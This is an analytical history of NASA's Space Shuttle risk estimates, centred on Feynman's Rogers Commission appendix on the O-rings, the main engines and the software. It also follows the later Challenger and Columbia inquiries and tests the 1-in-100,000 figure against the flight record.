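Management's figure seems to have been a goal that people came to use as an estimate. According to the Los Angeles Times, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told two House subcommittees in March 1986 that NASA relied on engineering judgment, not calculation, to reach a "design objective" of one failure in 100,000 uses. He objected that the panel's calculations left out advances in rocket design and the safety margins built into rockets that carry people.

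NASA had to estimate the risk of a Shuttle accident because it planned to launch plutonium-powered spacecraft on the Shuttle. Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how the estimates were made in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The first study found that solid rocket boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that these numbers had "no quantitative justification at all". Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and used 1 in 100,000.

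The risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Robin Dillon (2001) give a similar history in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*. They write that NASA required analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, and that these experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. Hirata (2011), in *Safety of large devices as seen by R. Feynman*, quotes a later passage in which Feynman described a NASA document that put the chance of a certain pipe bursting at 1 in 10 million. Feynman thought it obvious that someone had chosen the figures for the separate parts to add up to 1 in 100,000. He was guessing at the motive, but his guess fits Silveira's testimony about a design objective.

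NASA had some reason to distrust calculated risks. According to Jones, a study during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5 percent, and NASA's administrator stopped such work for fear that the numbers would do "irreparable harm". Paté-Cornell and Dillon agree that the Apollo estimates were far too gloomy, because analysts had combined pessimistic values for each part. These errors were a reason to improve the calculations, but they didn't support using a figure that nobody had calculated.

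In a 1985 safety study of the plutonium flights, NASA wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also pointed out that NASA refused to estimate reliability from past flights, yet justified the refusal by citing its history of success.

### Why 24 safe flights prove little

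Before 51-L, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. If each flight carries the same independent chance *p* of a loss, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest risk that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117, or about 12 percent.

The 24 successful flights before the accident ruled out only a very high risk of failure. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, NASA would have had a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights without losing a Shuttle. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000 would have required about 300,000 flights without a loss. The loss of the 25th flight was much stronger evidence against a risk that low. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 25 flights is only about 1 in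 4,000, compared with 22 percent at 1 in 100.

Feynman argued that if the risk was not tiny, flights should produce evidence of it, in the form of near failures, well before a disaster. The eroded O-rings were such evidence. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a statistical analysis by Kaplan showing that the near misses before Challenger could have pointed to a much higher risk than NASA believed. On The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, Feynman compared the managers to a child who runs into the road several times, comes back unhurt and concludes that the parent's warnings were wrong.

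NASA's managers argued that the O-ring damage stayed within a tested margin. On flight 51-C, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of its radius deep, whereas in an experiment a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. The managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that engineers use a safety factor to allow for unexpected loads or flaws in the material. If a bridge is designed to carry three times its expected load, and the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The same reasoning applied to the O-rings, which were not designed to erode at all.

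Just before the ice-water demonstration, Mulloy had given the commission a physical reason to think the erosion would stay limited. The jet of gas would stop once the space between the putty and the ring had filled to the motor's pressure. He also cited the tests in which damaged rings had still sealed. This would have been reassuring if engineers could predict how deep a jet would cut before it stopped. They used a formula in which

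erosion depth ∝ (heat)^0.58.

The O-ring erosion model first calculated the heat at the point where the gas jet hit the ring, a step Feynman accepted as reasonable physics. The rest was curve fitting. The model treated erosion as a power of the heat, with an exponent taken from the best straight line through a logarithmic plot of data for a similar material. This implied that doubling the heat would increase the erosion by about half. But some measured points were twice the fitted value and others half of it. A ring with a predicted erosion of a third of its radius could therefore lose two thirds, which would cut the supposed safety factor from three to 1.5. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable because it depended on holes in the putty, and blow-by meant that a ring could fail with little or no erosion.

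### The main engines

All three main engines worked perfectly on 51-L. Feynman studied them to find out whether NASA had relaxed its standards there too.

Feynman thought the engineering was generally of high quality but objected to how NASA had developed the engine. Aircraft engine makers usually test materials first, then individual parts, and finally the whole engine. NASA had designed and assembled the Shuttle engine all at once, with relatively little testing of its parts beforehand. Finding the cause of a cracked blade could mean running, and perhaps destroying, a complete engine. NASA had wanted each engine to last 55 missions, but it had been replacing the high-pressure fuel pump every three or four missions.

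Feynman estimated the risk from faults that nobody had yet discovered. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, with about 16 serious failures. Thirteen of these came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so engineers were evidently fixing problems. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, so this gives

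250,000 / 500 = 500 engine-missions, or a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

With three engines, the chance of a surprise on a flight would be about 3 in 500. However, some failures would not destroy the vehicle, and the Shuttle could abort a flight on two engines. Feynman therefore decided he could not justify an estimate below 1 in 500 for the risk of mission failure from unknown faults. Known problems would add to that risk. The guess was fairly generous to NASA, because if failures had continued at the rate of the second half, there would have been six in the next 250,000 seconds, or about 1 in 83 per engine per mission.

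His most detailed example was the turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pump. NASA had apparently started with a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft. The rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time being certified, and it counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA replaced so many parts that it began applying the rule to components instead of whole engines. Then it found cracks in the second-stage blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power.

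If NASA had kept the factor of two and applied it to the worst sample, it would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds. Instead, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which was how long the first cracked set had run when inspectors found the crack. Officials called this conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that was 1,900. Feynman replied that they were relying on a single good sample. Two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The crack in the first set could also have formed at any time after its last clean inspection at 1,100 seconds, and later tests found cracks at 1,150. One of Challenger's engines would have been very close to the limit by the end of the flight.

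NASA then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, because cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find and replace damaged blades between flights. Feynman conceded that this might be true, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and none had broken off. But three engines were not many, and NASA had adopted the more lenient definition after the blades failed the stricter one. He also reported that blades with a new shape and surface treatment had not cracked so far, so the changes might have solved the problem.

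### The flight software

Feynman used the orbiter's computers as a counterexample from inside NASA. Four identical computers ran the same program and compared results, and if one computer's results differed, the others excluded it. This protected the crew against a broken computer but not against a programming error, which all four would share. A fifth computer held only the programs for ascent and descent.

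Programmers checked each new line of code, then larger sections, then the complete system. A separate group then looked for faults, testing the software as a sceptical customer would. NASA treated any error this group found as very serious and investigated how it had arisen. The group had found only about six in the program's history. Feynman found no gradual lowering of standards here. Some managers wanted to cut the expensive tests because the software had worked for so long, but he urged NASA to keep them and save money by requesting fewer software changes instead.

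In his later lecture, Feynman called the avionics "completely satisfactory", but in the appendix he had praised only the computers. NASA had kept using an unreliable type of temperature sensor for 18 months, until two failed together and it had to call off a launch. It used the same type again on a later flight.

### A risk of about one percent

Feynman concluded that the Shuttle flew with a chance of failure "of the order of a percent" and said it was difficult to be more accurate. He did not show how he combined his figures. Adding slightly less than 1 in 100 for each of the two boosters and at least 1 in 500 for the engines gives about 2 percent, which is consistent with his conclusion. He did not study the orbiter's structure or the external tank, so their risks would add to this total.

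The evidence behind Feynman's figures was thin. He interviewed the independent consultant and Rocketdyne's engineers informally, and did not say how many people he spoke to at Rocketdyne. He had three written answers from Marshall. He also asked after the accident, when engineers may have been more willing to give a high number. He gave no margins of error, whereas a later National Academies study plotted the risk of losing the vehicle as a curve whose width showed how uncertain the estimate was. Feynman's figures are too imprecise to show whether the true risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 300, but they are enough to discredit 1 in 100,000, since even Rocketdyne's estimate, for the engines alone, was ten times higher.

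Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or they might have believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. In his lecture, he combined these into a theory that managers who had oversold the Shuttle to Congress did not want to hear about its problems, because not knowing let them make their promises more honestly. He admitted that many people had told him he was wrong. One sceptic, Hans Mark, who was NASA's deputy administrator until 1984, told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that he had ordered a review of the O-rings in April 1984. The review took 15 months, which Mark thought far too long.

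Feynman thought the worst result of the exaggeration was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the Shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner. He urged NASA to be realistic about costs, schedules and risks, even if the government then withdrew its support. He ended the appendix by writing that "reality must take precedence over public relations, for nature cannot be fooled".

### The dispute over publication

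Feynman wrote a paper on his findings for the other commissioners, and Keel, the executive director, promised to show it to all of them. Feynman later discovered that Ride and Acheson had not seen it. After the members read it, several wanted it in the main report. Feynman agreed to an appendix because his style was too personal for the main report, but Keel then crossed out whole sections as repetitive.

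Rogers wanted to add a tenth recommendation, that the administration and the nation continue to support NASA. Feynman thought this was outside the commission's task. It reminded him of the August 1985 briefing, which had combined warnings about the O-rings with advice to keep flying. Rogers told Feynman that the other members had outvoted him, but there had been no meeting, and two of the three members Feynman telephoned did not know what he was referring to. Feynman sent Rogers a telegram asking to have his signature removed from the report unless the commission dropped the recommendation and printed his appendix without further changes. After Kutyna mediated, the commission printed the appendix and turned the recommendation into a "concluding thought" that "urges" support for NASA.

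According to Motherboard (2016), Feynman threatened to resign and called for a pause in Shuttle flights. His own account mentions only a threat to withdraw his signature from the report, and in the appendix he asked for realistic schedules, not a halt. He also described the quarrel differently at different times. On 9 June 1986 he told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that press reports of a clash were "terribly exaggerated" and mentioned only minor changes of wording, but the next year he said the commission had "railroaded" him into modifying his work. In *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry*, Feynman (1988) wrote that he liked Rogers, the chairman, but could not rule out that Rogers was a good enough politician to know how to make Feynman like him.

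## What later inquiries and flights showed, 1986 to 2026

### The recommendations and NASA's response

The Rogers Commission unanimously adopted nine recommendations. First, it told NASA to redesign or eliminate the joint, and not to rule out any design early because of schedule, cost or a wish to reuse existing hardware. It also wanted the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, to form an independent committee to oversee the new design.

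Many of the commission's other recommendations concerned management. Project managers had felt more answerable to their own centres than to the Shuttle programme, and money and vital information had often bypassed the programme manager. The commission wanted the programme manager to control the funding and all Shuttle work at the centres. It criticised Marshall's managers for isolating themselves and failing to pass on full and timely safety information. It called for a safety office, independent of the Shuttle programme, whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. NASA and its main contractors were to review every critical part, and the National Research Council was to audit the review. The commission told NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support, and urged the country not to depend on a single launch vehicle again. The remaining recommendations covered landing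 safety, crew escape and maintenance.

NASA moved control of the programme to Washington. Its 1987 *Implementation of the Recommendations of the Presidential Commission* described a new Shuttle director at headquarters, who held the budget and oversaw Marshall's projects through a deputy. Under a process NASA was still setting up, only the director would approve, lift or waive a launch constraint. Before the accident, Mulloy had waived one himself at Marshall. Safety staff would attend the main pre-launch meetings, and contractors would reaffirm in writing the day before launch that they were ready. NASA also replaced Marshall's booster manager and the directors of Marshall, Kennedy and Johnson.

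As Jones records, NASA redesigned the boosters and created the safety office. Shuttle flights resumed in September 1988, and NASA flew 110 more missions before it retired the fleet in July 2011. That was fewer than five a year, compared with the 24 it had once aimed for. In 1996 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how NASA now made launch decisions. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) reported that NASA had created an open culture and many channels for raising concerns.

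### Disputes over the cause

Congress was the first to challenge the commission's explanation. In October 1986, after ten hearings with 60 witnesses, the House Committee on Science and Technology published *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*. The committee agreed that the joint's design was faulty and that Marshall should have passed on Thiokol's concerns about the cold. But it held that the underlying problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top people at NASA and its contractors, not "poor communication or inadequate procedures". It argued that these people had known about the damage and had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month programme of repairs.

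The committee worried that NASA circulated so much information that managers had trouble picking out what was important. It also accepted that Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure to fly more often. Its view of the main engines was closer to Feynman's than to that of the commission's main report. It cited the cracked turbine blades and suggested that NASA consider limiting the engines to their standard 104 percent thrust except in emergencies.

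The House committee and the commission differed mostly in emphasis, since the commission had also blamed NASA and Thiokol for accepting growing risk. The committee went too far when it wrote that information about the joint had reached all levels of Shuttle management, because word of the August 1985 briefing at headquarters never reached Aldrich at Level II. But its account better explains why flights continued after that briefing, when headquarters knew about the joint's problems. The commission's account is better on the night before the launch, when Moore and Aldrich could have stopped it but had not heard of Thiokol's objections.

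Neither account says much about why experienced engineers and managers misjudged the damage so badly for so long. The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). According to Jones, she started with a theory that competitive pressure leads people in organisations to break rules, and Challenger at first seemed to fit. She then found that actions which looked like violations had followed NASA's procedures. A waiver, for example, was based on a formal risk assessment, and the people who signed it believed they were doing their jobs properly.

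Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. When a joint came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the Shuttle could tolerate it. The next damaged joint then looked like something they already understood, and slightly worse damage needed only a slightly broader justification. Pressure to produce flights encouraged this, and the layers of the organisation hid how serious the problem had become. She concluded: "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster." She also argued that by blaming middle managers, the commission had drawn attention away from top administrators and let NASA treat the problem as solved once it replaced a few people.

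Vaughan's account fits the years from 1981 to 1985 well. It explains how a standard of no erosion became a limit on erosion without anyone deciding to abandon safety, and why managers still defended their decisions after the accident. It fits the evidence about rules less well, since NASA's rules required Marshall to report the O-ring constraint and the teleconference to Level II, and Marshall reported neither. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that the formal readiness review for 51-L had followed procedure, which supports Vaughan, but it also found that Reinartz may have violated NASA policy by not telling Moore about the teleconference.

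NASA's safety division took a harsher view than Vaughan. Its *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988), written by a team of contractors, says that both managers and workers had ignored some requirements, and that managers had pressed staff to break rules to keep to the schedule. The team worked mainly from the commission's and the House committee's investigations, so the report is another reading of largely the same evidence.

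Participants in the teleconference also disagreed about how normal it was. Russell remembered it as an ordinary readiness review, which fits Vaughan's picture of people following routine, but Boisjoly rejected that description.

Jones also objects that people can follow rules faithfully and still cause a disaster if the rules are bad, a possibility he says Vaughan did not mention. More fundamentally, he blames the Shuttle's design. The crew sat beside the rockets, not above them as in Apollo, and had no escape system, so better management could have prevented some accidents but not all. The design explains why a leaking joint was fatal, but not why NASA kept flying with one. Jones also draws on normal accident theory, which holds that complex, tightly linked systems inevitably have accidents that nobody can predict. Challenger is a poor example, because Boisjoly had described the failure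 in writing six months earlier.

### Columbia

NASA flew 87 Shuttle missions after Challenger before losing a second orbiter, Columbia, in 2003. Almost 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external tank hit Columbia's left wing and made a hole in it. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas got in through the hole and destroyed the orbiter, killing the crew. Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger.

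The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced a history much like that of the O-rings. The Shuttle's designers had not expected foam to damage the orbiter, but foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights with usable images. Because every orbiter had come home, NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the incident a lower priority than similar earlier ones and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight.

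The board found several other failings from 1986:

- **Burden of proof.** Engineers wanted military images of Columbia's wing. Managers asked them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, although only the pictures could have shown how bad the damage was.
- **Safety staff.** NASA had again cut its safety offices to save money, and still had no systematic way of spotting trends. Safety representatives attended the meetings about Columbia, unlike the Challenger teleconference, but they only listened and agreed.
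- **Schedule.** Managers were trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, was also due to manage launch integration for the next mission, and her priority was to avoid delaying it.
- **Lost warnings.** Boeing's analysts used a computer model to estimate the damage, for an impact 400 times outside the range in which anyone had validated it. They reported their doubts, but a manager left these out when briefing the senior team.

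The Columbia board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers had left about the joint. Columbia's engineers also had days to discuss the damage, whereas the decision to launch Challenger took one evening.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission asked for, but managers had later undone them. This finding is hard to reconcile with the open culture GAO's auditors had reported seven years earlier. The culture may have worsened as NASA cut staff, or the auditors may have given too much weight to new communication channels that people were afraid to use.

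The board adopted Vaughan's idea of normalization, and according to Jones she contributed to its report, so its agreement does not independently confirm her view. The repeated mistakes are stronger evidence, because different managers made them about a different part of the Shuttle, and the faults of a few people at Marshall do not easily explain that. But the board overstated one parallel when it wrote that NASA had demoted the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R before Challenger. According to the Rogers Commission's history, NASA changed the label from 1R to the stricter 1 in 1982 and then carried on as before.

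The board also objected to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers believed their reviews had shown each flight to be safe. This is a fair correction about what the managers thought, but Feynman's point about evidence still holds, because a safe flight is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, whatever the managers believed.

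### NASA's later risk estimates

While NASA prepared to resume shuttle flights, a National Research Council committee audited how the agency judged risk. The chairman was Alton Slay, a retired Air Force general, and one member was Bruce Hoadley, who later co-wrote the statistical study of cold launches. In its 1988 report, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management*, the committee found that NASA still relied on subjective judgment when accepting risks. NASA wrote a justification for flying with each critical part, and the committee thought these justifications tended to favor evidence that the design was safe and sometimes left out significant evidence against it. NASA was also waiving an average of two launch criteria per launch.

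In the full audit, the committee counted 159 changes that NASA had made mandatory before the next flight. Most dealt with problems engineers had known about before Challenger. Few came from the formal safety analyses, which accounted for only four of the 48 changes to the orbiter. This supports the House committee's view that NASA had often known about a problem but lacked the will to act on it.

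NASA's rules treated all Criticality 1 and 1R parts alike, so managers had to spread their attention over likely and remote dangers. The National Research Council committee recommended that NASA use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely each failure was, but warned against putting the numbers ahead of sound engineering judgment. The committee also questioned whether the software checks that Feynman had admired were independent, because IBM both wrote the software and did most of the testing that was meant to be independent.

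NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment, with mixed results at first. A limited assessment in 1998, five years before the loss of Columbia, estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 234 per flight. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, presented the most complete version. Almost 200 people had contributed to the model, which estimated the risk at 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The previous version's estimate was 1 in 67, and NASA had since reduced the danger from foam.

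Hamlin and colleagues noted that their estimate of 1 in 85 agreed well with the actual record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weaker evidence for their model than it seems, because they knew about both accidents when they built it, and because their estimate was for the improved Shuttle of 2009, while 1 in 65 is an average over all 129 flights.

NASA's analysts then used the model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had really been. In their published abstract for this work, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, wrote that the risk had hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a Florida Today report on the study, which gave a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine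 flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. A later paper by other risk analysts gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. All these figures are roughly ten times worse than the 1 in 100 of the engineers Feynman cited. If the Florida Today figures are right, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely:

(8/9)^9 × (9/10)^15 ≈ 0.07.

So NASA was either quite lucky before Challenger or the estimates are somewhat too high.

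John Shannon, then the Shuttle programme manager, was partly right when he said there had been "no way to know at the time" how high the risk was. A detailed assessment in 1985 would have understated the danger, but NASA could have learned from it that the risk was about 2,000 times management's figure. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimated what such an assessment would have shown just before 51-L. They removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents by replacing the early risks of motor failure and debris with modern values. The actual risk was about five times as high as the assessment would have predicted, so with an actual risk of 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50.

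### The 1986 figures and the later flights

The 110 flights after Challenger are a test of the figures in Feynman's appendix because he wrote it before they flew. If every flight has the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)^110. NASA lost one Shuttle, Columbia, on those flights.

| Risk per flight | No loss in 110 flights | Exactly one loss | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
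| 1 in 50 | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.9% | 1.1% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

The Shuttle flew 110 missions after Challenger, and one, Columbia in 2003, ended in the loss of the vehicle. NASA had about a 67 percent chance of losing at least one Shuttle over those missions if the risk per flight was about 1 in 100, as Feynman estimated, and about a 0.1 percent chance if it was 1 in 100,000, as management claimed. The result fits Feynman's estimate far better, but a single loss is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 4,300 to 1 in 20.

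The risk also changed over time. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 percent. It rose by about 80 percent in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent. The later flights therefore tested a changing vehicle that was, on average, safer than the one Feynman had studied. They also cast some doubt on the retrospective estimates. A 40 percent cut from 1 in 10 leaves a risk of 6 percent, and at that rate NASA would have had only about a 0.5 percent chance of flying 87 missions without a loss. Either other improvements reduced the risk much further before Columbia, as Benjamin and colleagues believe, or the estimates for the early flights are too high.

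Management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss per flight predates Challenger, so it can be tested against all 135 Shuttle flights. At that rate, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would be less than one in a million.

Feynman's figures for the boosters fit the later record less well. The 110 later flights used 220 boosters, and none destroyed a Shuttle. At his rate of 1 in 50 for a mature solid rocket, the chance of that is about 1 percent, and at 1 in 100 it is about 11 percent. The redesigned boosters were probably safer than he thought solid rockets could easily be, and Hamlin and colleagues put the risk of a catastrophic motor failure at 1 in 1,530 per flight. The largest single risk in their estimate was a strike on the orbiter by a tiny meteoroid or piece of space debris, at 1 in 277. Feynman had not studied that danger or the external tank, whose foam destroyed Columbia.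 His total was about right for the later Shuttle, but much of the risk came from parts of the vehicle he had not examined.
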